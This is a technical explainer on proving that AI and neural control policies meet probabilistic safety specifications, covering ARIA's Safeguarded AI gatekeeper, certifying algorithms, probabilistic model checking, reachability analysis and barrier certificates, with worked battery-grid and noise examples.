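# Proof certificates that an AI policy meets a probabilistic safety specification

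## What has to be proved about a policy, and what counts as a certificate

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement, whereas testing means running the system many times and looking for failures. Chip designers and aircraft engineers have long used formal verification. Newer work applies it to a *policy*, which control engineers call a controller. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from what it observes. Because most of what a policy acts on involves chance, researchers can rarely prove that harm is impossible. The realistic aim is to prove that the probability of harm stays below a stated number, and to provide a *certificate*, an object that a small, simple program can use to confirm the claim.

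In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made this the goal of a £59 million programme. The opening call, ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, invited researchers who could develop formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs about neural networks. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (davidad), wrote its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which proposed a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety requirement stated in its terms. Other copies of the AI models would search for a proof that a given policy meets the requirement, while a training loop adjusted the policy until such a proof was possible. Operators would deploy the policy only after its certificate had passed the check.

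The goal of the machine-learning strand was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller for a system of some importance. The controller had to have proved bounds on its failure probability, outperform uncertified alternatives and cope better with adverse events. ARIA has since cancelled that strand and describes the change on its *funded projects* page as a strategic pivot.

### The statement

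Suppose a neural network runs a large battery on an island's power grid. Every hour it reads the battery's charge, the demand and the output of the wind turbines, and chooses to charge, discharge or hold. Harm here means a blackout, which happens when the battery is empty while demand exceeds generation.

The *world model* M is a formal description of the states this grid can be in and of how one state leads to the next. A common kind is the *Markov decision process*. For each state and each action it gives a probability for every possible next state, and the past matters only through the present state. Once a policy π has fixed what to do in each state, only chance remains, and "the probability of a blackout within a year" becomes a definite number. A *specification* is the formal demand on that number. It needs a set A of starting states (say, any charge above 40 per cent in any weather),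 a time limit T and a bound p. The task is then to prove:

for every state s in A, P(blackout by time T, starting from s, under π in M) ≤ p

Because the statement must hold for every starting state, a low average failure rate is not enough. A controller that always fails from one starting state in a hundred, and never from the others, has an average failure rate of 1 per cent, but it does not satisfy the statement for any p below 1. The time limit also matters. If the chance of a blackout is one in 100 million each hour, independently, the chance over a year is about 8.8 in 100,000, which meets a bound of one in 10,000. Over ten years it is about 8.8 in 10,000, which exceeds the bound, and over unlimited time a blackout is certain.

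Dalrymple's general form is slightly broader. It requires that, if the state satisfies condition A at time t₀, the probability that it satisfies condition B at time t₁ lies in a range [l, u] for all values of the parameters θ. The battery statement is the case l = 0 and u = p. B depends only on the state at t₁, but the modeller can account for earlier blackouts by adding a flag to the state that switches on at the first blackout and never switches off.

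Harm to people is harder to write down than an empty battery. The thesis has an example, which in near-plain notation is:

E over ω [ some person v is harmed in M(AI controller, ω) and v is not harmed in M(do nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω fixes every unknown, including the wind, the faults and the demand. The model runs twice on the same ω, once with the AI in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. The expectation of a yes-or-no quantity is a probability, so the formula allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

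If a storm blacks out the island whatever the battery does, the blackout therefore does not count against the controller. But a controller that shifts a blackout from a hundred houses to one different house does violate the condition in that ω, because someone in that house is worse off and the formula does not offset this harm against the benefit to the hundred. The condition also depends heavily on what "do nothing" means, since an idle battery is an easier baseline to match than the old controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches another definition, in which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level when a different event would have brought about a better one. The modeller must supply the default. The paper calls implementing this definition in a complex world model a challenge, "to put it mildly".

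The counterfactual form also requires M to be a causal model in which both runs share the same random draws, because the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process do not determine how often the two runs fail together. Suppose each run ends in a blackout with probability one in 1,000. The probability that the AI's run ends in a blackout and the idle run does not could be anything from zero to one in 1,000, depending on how much the two sets of bad cases overlap.

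*A list of core AI safety problems*, a post on the same plan (formerly called the Open Agency Architecture), starts from the premise that value is fragile and hard to specify. It therefore proposes to specify the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of asking for a proof that the policy does good.

### Why probability is not enough

A Markov decision process needs a probability for every transition. Decades of records may be available for estimating the wind's probabilities, but there may be no such data on whether the islanders will all plug in new electric cars on the same evening. *Nondeterminism*, also called Knightian uncertainty, handles such cases by listing the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must hold for each one. The statement to prove then begins "for every state s in A and every way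 of settling the nondeterministic choices".

Suppose the blackout probability is 1 in 100,000 if the cars stay away and 8 in 100,000 if they come. A modeller who assumes both cases are equally likely gets 4.5 in 100,000, so the policy meets a bound of 5 in 100,000. If the model instead treats the cars' arrival as nondeterministic, the policy fails because the bound must hold in the worst case, which is 8 in 100,000.

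The modeller cannot always treat all possibilities as equally likely. In a revised edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that not every space of possibilities has a probability measure, or even a standard base measure from which to define "equally likely". The modeller also cannot treat everything as nondeterministic. If the weather were nondeterministic, the proof would have to cover a month without wind, and no battery would meet the specification.

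The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accommodates both. A policy maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. A world model maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. If each set has a single member and the policy observes the whole state, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism, meaning sets with more than one member, especially for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence that nobody could audit. Wider sets give looser bounds, so more policies that would have been safe in practice fail verification.

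### Why an untrusted AI may do the search

A proof about a neural controller can be very hard to find, and the programme planned to have untrusted AI systems find it. The justification comes from algorithm design. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an answer y together with a witness w. A separate *checker* reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

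Their tutorial example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins different colours. An ordinary program returns yes or no. A certifying program returns the colouring if the answer is yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of links if it is no, since colours cannot alternate around an odd loop. The checker only has to inspect the colouring or count the links in the loop. The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that such a loop always exists when the answer is no.

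For a policy, x consists of the world model, the policy, the starting states and the time limit; y is the claim that the probability of harm is at most p; and w is the certificate. A correct checker will not accept a false claim, even if the AI makes mistakes in its search for a certificate or tries to mislead. The AI may still fail to prove a true claim, so a rejected certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe.

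McConnell and colleagues require that a witness be easy to check and that it be easy to see why a valid witness means the answer is right. A complete log of the computation meets only the first condition, because it doesn't show that the answer is right until someone has proved the program correct. An empty witness meets only the second, because the checker has to solve the whole problem again. For the battery, a certificate that meets both conditions could be a table with an upper bound on the blackout probability for every state and every number of hours left. The checker confirms the table one step at a time. If the states are continuous, a function replaces the table.

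The claim can cover one action at a time instead of a whole policy in advance. Dalrymple also describes a verifier fast enough to run during operation, which passes an action only if a backup controller could still return the system to safety. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous step's check already established that it could recover from there.

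The trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, is still large. The checker is a small part of it. Dalrymple and colleagues put a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code, and the thesis requires a formal proof that the checker is correct. The trusted base also includes the theorem that a valid certificate implies the bound, and the computer that runs the checker. It includes the world model, which the thesis would have teams of humans audit, and the specification, including A, T and p. The network on the island must also compute the same function as the network in the proof. The thesis lists a compiler that would assure this, but only as a stretch goal. Ammann, in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, observes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and that outsiders will need good reason to believe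 a proof concerns the system in front of them.

### Tests, estimates and robustness proofs

AI developers mostly rely on evaluations and red-teaming. Evaluations put a finite set of questions or situations to a model and count the bad responses. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke bad responses. A failure found by either method is real evidence of a problem, as Dalrymple grants, but a clean result is weak evidence about anything that wasn't tested. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

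A statistical estimate is better than a bare test result because it comes with a margin of error. About 30,000 independent simulated years without a blackout support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a blackout in a given year is below one in 10,000. But the claim concerns an average over the distribution the starting states came from, and a policy exactly at the limit would produce such a clean record one time in twenty. The estimate therefore involves a second probability besides p, the chance that the tester was lucky, which a proved bound does not.

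A vehicle that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. A clean record of that length is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues imply when they suggest that a vehicle with such a record probably fails less than once in a million miles. Their more important caveat is that human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them, and the earlier record would then no longer apply. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone cannot support an assurance case that needs very high confidence. Road tests still have the advantage over proofs that they do not depend on a model of the road.

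Many published proofs about neural networks concern only the relation between the network's inputs and its outputs. A typical robustness proof for the battery controller would show that a 1 per cent error in the charge reading never changes the chosen action. The same result could hold for a controller that steadily drains the battery. To establish physical safety, a proof has to use the world model to connect the controller's actions to their outcomes.

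### Levels of verification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from V0 to V10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. V0 provides no quantitative guarantee. V1 uses ad hoc tests, V2 uses a standard set of tests, and V3 uses tests generated by filling in a template at random. V4 and V5 use fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating new inputs to make the system fail. At V5, the tool also monitors the system's internal states. V6 and above include a mathematical claim about coverage.

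| Level | What the verifier does | What a finite run establishes |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | An estimate with unknown error |
| V7 | Adds a search that goes first to where failure seems likeliest | An estimate with unknown error, but better odds of having met the bad cases |
| V8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a given time | An estimate with a known margin |
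| V9 | Proves a *sound bound*, a number no lower than the true probability of failure in the world model | The bound |
| V10 | Gives a proof short enough for a person to read and check | The bound, with reasons a person can follow |

The authors add that V9 is good enough for formal proofs, since people can read the checker instead of the proof. They also write that strong guarantees need V8, V9 or V10.

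The thesis's original goal was V9, with a proof-search strand meant to "establish an upper bound" on the probability that a learned controller violates its specification. The revised edition broadened the goal to the range V7–V9, allowing estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" provided that they incorporate adversarial training. Its subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". Dalrymple's stated reason for the changes was that it was uncertain whether AI systems could find the proofs. Exact reasoning about a large world model may be intractable, but a neural network can learn to approximate the probabilities quickly. However, V7 is below the level that Dalrymple and his co-authors had set for strong guarantees.

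Convergence in the limit means that the error eventually becomes as small as one likes, but it puts no bound on how long that takes. Suppose the battery's true blackout probability is one in 1,000, ten times the permitted level, and comes entirely from a rare lull in the wind. A thousand simulated years have a 37 per cent chance of containing no blackout, and the estimate is then zero. With plain independent simulation this does little damage, because the error formula is known. A thousand runs without a blackout support only an upper bound of about three in 1,000, which is too weak to certify one in 10,000. This is V8. If the zero comes from a trained network for which no such formula exists, the convergence theorem is still true, but the operator cannot use it to bound the error in that estimate.

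Nondeterminism makes the problem worse. At V7, an adversarial search looks for the worst way of settling the nondeterministic choices. Even if it computes the probability exactly for every case it tries, the highest value it finds may be below the true worst case. Stopping the search early can therefore lead to accepting an unsafe policy, whereas a loose V9 bound can lead to rejecting a safe one.

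The revised edition also broadened "certificate" to include the trace, or step-by-step record, of a randomised algorithm with a proof that it is asymptotically or probably approximately correct. The checker confirms that the trace is valid and that its random numbers match a public source, which stops the searcher from picking a lucky run. McConnell and colleagues' objection to bare logs does not apply, because the algorithm comes with a correctness proof. But where that proof is only asymptotic, the trace certifies only that a convergent algorithm was run honestly and produced a certain number, not that the probability of harm is below that number.

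## Certificates from probabilistic model checking and reachability analysis

The simplest world models have finitely many states. Suppose the battery's charge, the demand and the wind can each take only a few values. The operator can then run the neural policy once in every state and record its actions in a table, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size. It only has to account for chance and any nondeterministic choices by the environment, such as when the islanders plug in their cars. *Probabilistic model checkers* are programs that compute the probability of reaching a bad state in such a model. Two established ones are PRISM and Storm.

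### One inequality per state

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. If the environment has no choices, these probabilities satisfy one equation per state: x is 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere x(s) equals the expected value of x in the next state. A certificate does not have to solve these equations. It can be any list of nonnegative numbers such that

x(s) = 1 if s is bad

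x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, c, s′) · x(s′) for every other state s and every environment choice c

Here P(s, c, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under choice c, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Each number on the list is then an upper bound on the probability of failure from that state, whatever the environment does.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the probability of failure is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, and x is at least this large in every state. Suppose x is an upper bound on the probability of failing within n steps from every state. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps from s is the average, over possible next states, of the probability of failing within n steps from there. That average is at most the average of x over the same states, which is at most x(s) by the inequality. So x is an upper bound for every n, and therefore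 for unlimited time. The checker computes one weighted sum for each state and choice and compares it with x(s), without repeating this argument.

If a machine fails with probability 0.01 at each step, shuts down safely with probability 0.09 and keeps running with probability 0.9, then the probability x that it eventually fails satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.9x, so x = 0.1. A certificate with x = 0.12 passes because 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.118, which is below 0.12. A false claim of 0.09 does not pass because 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.091, which is above 0.09.

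For a claim with a time limit T, the modeller can add a clock to the state, which multiplies the number of states by roughly T. This gives the battery table described earlier, with an entry for every number of hours left.

### Unsound answers from model checkers

The usual way to solve the equations is *value iteration*. The program starts with x = 0 in every state that isn't bad and repeatedly replaces each of these values with the expected value of x in the next state. After n rounds, x(s) is the probability of failing within n steps from s, which is never above the true probability of failing. Many implementations have stopped when a round changes each x(s) by less than a small threshold. For the machine above and a threshold of 0.001, the program stops after 23 rounds and reports about 0.0911, but the true probability is 0.1. The checker rejects 0.0911 because it is less than 0.01 + 0.9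 × 0.0911, which is about 0.092.

The remaining error can be large even when the last round changes the answer very little. If the machine is slower, and at each step fails with probability 0.00001, stops with probability 0.00009 and continues with probability 0.9999, the true probability of failure is still 0.1. The first round changes the answer from 0 to 0.00001. That change is already below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk 10,000 times too low.

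*Interval iteration* avoids this by running a second iteration downwards from x = 1 and stopping only when the two runs are close together. For the first machine, the runs come within 0.001 of each other after 66 rounds, at about 0.0999 and 0.1009. The upper number is a valid certificate. A state that leads back to itself forever has a true failure probability of 0, but the upper run stays at 1 there, so the program has to find and merge such loops before iterating.

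Even a sound algorithm may have a faulty implementation. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and mistakes in third-party software as ways a model checker can go wrong. The paper extends Storm to produce certificates for upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a set of states, and on expected costs. A certificate for an upper bound on a probability must satisfy the inequality above. This method is complete for finite models, meaning that every true upper bound has a certificate, because the exact probabilities always satisfy the inequality.

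A certificate for a lower bound reverses the inequality and adds a second list, r, which bounds the distance to the bad states. The reversed inequality, "x is at most its expected next value", is not enough by itself. An idle state that always returns to itself and never fails satisfies it with x = 1, yet the true probability of failure is 0. The list r prevents this error. Its value is 0 in a bad state and elsewhere at least one more than the smallest r among the possible next states. The checker allows x to be positive only where r is finite, so x must be 0 in the idle state, where r ≥ 1 + r holds only if r is infinite. A lower bound can prove that a policy breaks its safety limit, or that it finishes a task with at least a given probability. If the claim concerns the worst environment, the certificate must also identify which choices cause the failure.

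Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, because a number rounded to the nearest value a computer can store may narrowly violate the inequality it must satisfy. Chatterjee and colleagues obtained more valid certificates by always rounding in the safe direction and by combining each new number with part of the old one. They also used an exact algorithm that works with fractions, which never produced an invalid certificate. Together, the exact algorithm and the best variant of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each run.

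Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that a valid certificate implies the bound, and generated the checker from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions. It usually finished within a few seconds on models of up to about 100,000 states, and within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million. Finding a certificate was harder. The search usually took less than a minute on models of up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million. The proofs do not cover the software that turns a model description into a list of states and transitions, or the code that reads and writes files, so a mistake in either could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

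A million states is not many. Ten quantities with four possible values each already give 1,048,576.

### Cells with interval probabilities

A real battery's charge is continuous, so no list can have an entry for every state. *Abstraction* divides the states into finitely many cells. Two points in the same cell generally have different probabilities of moving to another cell, so the abstraction records the lowest and highest. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*. At each step, the probabilities can take any values within their intervals that sum to one, and the certificate must satisfy the inequality for the worst case. The checker can find the worst case by giving each next cell its minimum probability, then assigning the rest to the most dangerous cells first, up to each cell's maximum.

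Suppose the machine's running state is now a cell. The probability of failure per step is between 0.008 and 0.012, and the probability of remaining in the cell is between 0.89 and 0.91, depending on where in the cell the machine is. The probability of eventual failure is then at most about 0.133, the solution of x = 0.012 + 0.91x, and at least about 0.073, the solution of x = 0.008 + 0.89x. If the true probability is 0.1, discretisation has raised the provable upper bound by a third. The true probability may vary less than these bounds suggest, because the worst case allows the machine to be at the worst point of the cell at every step, even if it couldn't stay there. Smaller cells narrow the intervals for the per-step probabilities.

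*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) discusses tighter abstractions that bound the probability of landing in a whole cluster of cells, which rules out some combinations of probabilities that the separate intervals would allow. Intervals are also useful when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Mallik and Žikelić observe in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) that classical model checking assumes exact transition probabilities, while engineers rarely know quantities such as failure rates precisely.

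*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes another way to account for the discretisation error, which is to keep ordinary probabilities in the finite model and tighten the specification. If the next-state probabilities of the finite model and the original never differ by more than ε in total, their probabilities of failure within T steps differ by at most Tε. The designer then proves a bound of p − Tε on the finite model with a tool such as PRISM or Storm. For the battery, with a permitted risk of one in 10,000 over 8,760 hours, ε has to be below about 1.1 in 100 million to keep Tε smaller than the permitted risk.

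Some tools build the cells from data. *DARSY* (2026) needs only sampled transitions, not equations for the system. Its guarantees are "probably approximately correct", meaning that they hold except with a small stated probability of having drawn a misleading sample. These guarantees are closer to V8 than to V9 on the scale of verifiers. Filling the gaps between samples also reduces precision. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can vary between nearby states. The resulting enclosures can become large enough to include transitions that never occurred in the data, and the proof has to allow for any that lead to a bad cell.

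The greatest difficulty is *state-space explosion*: the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities in the model. With 100 cells per dimension, a model with two continuous quantities has 10,000 cells, one with three has a million and one with six has 10¹². At the rate of a million states in 30 seconds, checking a certificate for the six-dimensional model would take almost a year, and storing one eight-byte number per cell would take eight terabytes. Halving the width of the cells in six dimensions multiplies their number by 64.

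*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives results from an annual competition of tools for systems with random behaviour. Most of the abstraction tools in it design a controller rather than verify a given neural network, but the number of cells they need grows with dimension in the same way. On a two-dimensional patrol robot, the tool IntervalMDP.jl used 441 cells and took about four seconds to find a controller that provably reaches its target with probability 99.99 per cent, averaged over the cells. On a four-dimensional heating system with 1,225 cells, the best guarantee was only an 8 per cent probability of keeping two temperatures within half a degree of their target for six steps. That computation took a fraction of a second, so a finer grid was feasible. The tool used 4,915,200 cells for a seven-dimensional version, which is still only 8 to 15 per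 dimension. Computing a controller took an hour and three quarters, and the guaranteed probability of success was below one in ten billion from every cell.

The results were even worse for a vehicle with a seven-dimensional state. Building the abstraction's 157,500 cells took more than five hours, and computing the controller took another 25 hours. The certified probability of reaching the target was zero because no cell lay entirely inside the target, which is required to confirm an arrival in the abstraction.

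The tool SySCoRe did much better on the seven-dimensional heating system by first reducing it to a two-dimensional model, with a proved bound on the difference. It could then use nine million cells, about 3,000 per dimension, and it obtained a guarantee of up to about 97 per cent in 71 seconds. The comparison is not exact because different teams implemented different versions of the system. The system was also well suited to reduction because its dynamics are linear and the specification concerns the temperature of a single zone. Such a reduction is not available for a policy where all seven quantities matter in complicated ways.

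### Reachable sets of neural controllers

*Reachability analysis* does not use a fixed grid. The program starts with a set, such as a box, that contains every permitted starting state. It computes an enclosure of every action the network could choose from states in that set, and then an enclosure of every state the system could reach under those actions before the network acts again. The program repeats the procedure from this second enclosure until the time limit. If no state enclosure, including those that cover the times between the network's actions, contains an unsafe state, no run of the model can be unsafe. The sequence of enclosures could serve as a certificate, since a checker can confirm one step at a time that each set contains every state reachable from the previous set.

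Passing a set through a network means bounding the network's neurons layer by layer. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the output lies between the lines 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. These straight lines are easy to pass on to the next layer, but at z = 0 they allow any output up to 0.5, while the real neuron outputs 0. Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative loosens the bounds in this way.

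The slack then carries over into the next step and can grow. Suppose the state x is between −1 and 1, the controller chooses u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is 0.5x, so the set of possible states halves in width at every step. A program that records only the ranges of x and u computes that u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and so that x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its enclosure is almost 58 times as wide as the starting set, while the true set has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width. Modern tools prevent much of this by storing u as a function of x with a small error term. The enclosure can also grow because its shape doesn't fit the set. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, its size stays the same, but a program that replaces it with an upright enclosing box at each step has a box 32 times as wide after ten steps.

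Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes reduces the slack, because a network is closer to linear over a smaller region. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions split, so the explosion partly returns.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on twelve systems with neural controllers. The table gives times for three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, on some of the systems.

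| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
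| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, too many for a grid, and the proof covers five seconds of flight with 50 network decisions. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 separate starting boxes to complete the proof. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary.

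The docking system has only four variables, but none of the tools has solved it. Simulated runs look safe, but CORA's enclosure, in its developers' words, "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which limits speed to a nonlinear function of distance. Frequent decisions also make verification difficult. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA verified it only for a starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width in each dimension, which is under 3 per cent of the original volume.

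The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the researchers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the second in less than a hundredth of the time it took for the first. This supports the idea in *Safeguarded AI* of adjusting a policy until a proof becomes possible, though the task was very small.

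No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, and the most notable progress was that JuliaReach ran faster. The published results are verdicts and running times rather than certificates that a small separate checker could verify, so anyone relying on a verdict must still trust the tool that produced it. A proof also depends on details of the model that look harmless. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved the same controller safe when it acts every 0.05 seconds.

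### Adding random noise

The competition's neural systems contain no random noise. Their uncertainty is nondeterministic and comes from an unknown starting state in every system, a small bounded disturbance to the unicycle, and the pilot's choice of acceleration in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The analysis therefore determines whether failure is possible in the model, but not how probable it is. Adding normally distributed gusts of wind would make the method fail immediately, because a normal distribution is unbounded and every state would be reachable.

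The remedy is to exclude the extreme values and count their probability as failure. The designer chooses a range that the noise leaves with probability at most δ in any one step, then runs the reachability analysis allowing any noise value inside it. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state within T steps, the system can fail in that time only if the noise leaves the range at least once. This has probability at most Tδ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. With δ = 0.00001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001.

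For normally distributed noise, δ = 0.00001 gives a range of about 4.4 standard deviations in either direction. To meet the battery's target of one in 10,000 over a year of hourly steps, δ must be about 1.1 in 100 million, which widens the range only to about 5.7 standard deviations.

The more serious drawback is that the method treats noise inside the range as nondeterministic. The proof has to cover a gust of 4.4 standard deviations in the same direction at every step, although independent gusts mostly cancel out. If 100 gusts simply add up, the standard deviation of their sum is 10 times that of a single gust, but the enclosure has to allow for a sum of 440 single-gust standard deviations. A controller that keeps pulling the state back limits this build-up, and the method can still give useful bounds where the noise is small compared with the safety margin. To account for the cancellation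 without a grid, a proof has to average over the noise, which it can do by applying the inequality for finite models to a function of the continuous state.

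## Barrier and supermartingale certificates for neural policies

A *barrier certificate* is a function of this kind. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, showed that such a function can prove an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, without computing reachable sets. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps:

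B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state x

B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c for every other state x

Here x′ is the next state under the policy, E is the average over the noise, and γ and c are constants, with c ≥ 0. If all four conditions hold, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most γ + cT. When c = 0, the last condition is the same as the inequality for finite models, except that a formula replaces the list.

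The 2007 method did not include the term c. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the term to Kushner's 1967 work, which Steinhardt and Tedrake brought into barrier certificates in 2012.

### Why the conditions imply the bound

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. If c is positive, B may not be one, but *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses a standard repair, which is to add c for every step that remains. After k steps, let

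W = B(x) + c(T − k)

At each step, the expected value of B rises by at most c and the other term in W falls by exactly c, so W is a supermartingale. W starts at no more than γ + cT, and if the system reaches an unsafe state by time T, W is at least 1 at that moment.

The *maximal inequality* for supermartingales, also known as Ville's inequality, completes the proof. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Suppose a gambler starts with W₀, plays only fair or unfavourable games, never borrows, and stops on reaching λ. The gambler's expected final holding is at most W₀ and at least λ times the probability of reaching λ, which gives the inequality. Setting λ = 1 gives the bound γ + cT. When c = 0, the bound is γ for every T, and therefore for all time.

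### One controller, two certificates

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the next state is

x′ = x + π(x) + w

where π is a neural controller and w is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The system is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2, and it starts with |x| ≤ 0.2. Suppose too that a tool for bounding networks has verified that |x + π(x)| ≤ 0.5|x| at every safe state, so before the noise arrives the controller at least halves the distance to zero. The proof needs no other fact about the network.

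Try B(x) = x²/4. It is 1 when |x| = 2, and at most 0.04/4 = 0.01 at the start, so γ = 0.01. Because the noise has mean 0,

E[B(x′)] = ((x + π(x))² + 0.01)/4 ≤ 0.25 · B(x) + 0.0025

This is at most B(x) + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. The bound over 20 steps is 0.01 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.06. After 396 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

If the noise is normally distributed, the true probability of failure within 20 steps is negligible, because the unsafe region begins about 17 standard deviations from where the state settles. The certificate cannot establish this because it uses only the noise's mean and variance. Suppose instead that at each step w is 2 or −2, each with probability 0.00125, and is otherwise 0. This noise also has mean 0 and variance 0.01, but a system that starts at x = 0 fails within 20 steps with probability 4.9 per cent. No certificate that uses only the mean and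 variance can therefore prove a bound below 4.9 per cent.

A different function can make use of the normal distribution's thin tails. Let B(x) = exp(30x² − 120), which is again 1 when |x| = 2. At the start it is at most e^(−118.8). For normal noise, the formula for the expectation gives

E[B(x′)] ≤ 1.58 · exp(18.75x² − 120)

The right-hand side exceeds B(x) by the most at x = 0, so c is the excess there, about 0.58 · e^(−120). The bound over 20 steps is then about 10⁻⁵¹, down from 0.06, although the controller and the verified fact about it are the same as before.

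Improving the proof rule helps much less here. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the permitted rise in B depend on the state. For B(x) = x²/4, such a rule lowers the bound only from 0.06 to about 0.058.

If the noise in this example is normally distributed, no B can give a useful bound for all time, because a large enough gust will eventually come. Jagtap and colleagues write that c = 0 requires a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. That is slightly too strict, since c = 0 can also work when the noise is bounded. If |w| never exceeds 1, the controller above never leaves the safe region, and a function equal to 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones satisfies every condition with γ = c = 0.

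### A proof rule that was false

Checking that a function meets a certificate's conditions proves safety only if those conditions imply safety. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed a condition for continuous-time systems. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The paper claimed that if the controller keeps the expected rate of change of h at or above −h, the system stays safe forever with probability 1.

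*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim with Brownian motion, random movement with no tendency in either direction. Let the safe region be x ≥ 0 and let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is above −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at 1, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, has a 32 per cent chance of going below zero within one unit of time and is certain to do so eventually.

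The error was in a proof by induction over the time intervals between successive crossings of a fixed level. The proof assumed that these intervals together cover all time. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first touching it, so all the later intervals have zero length and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

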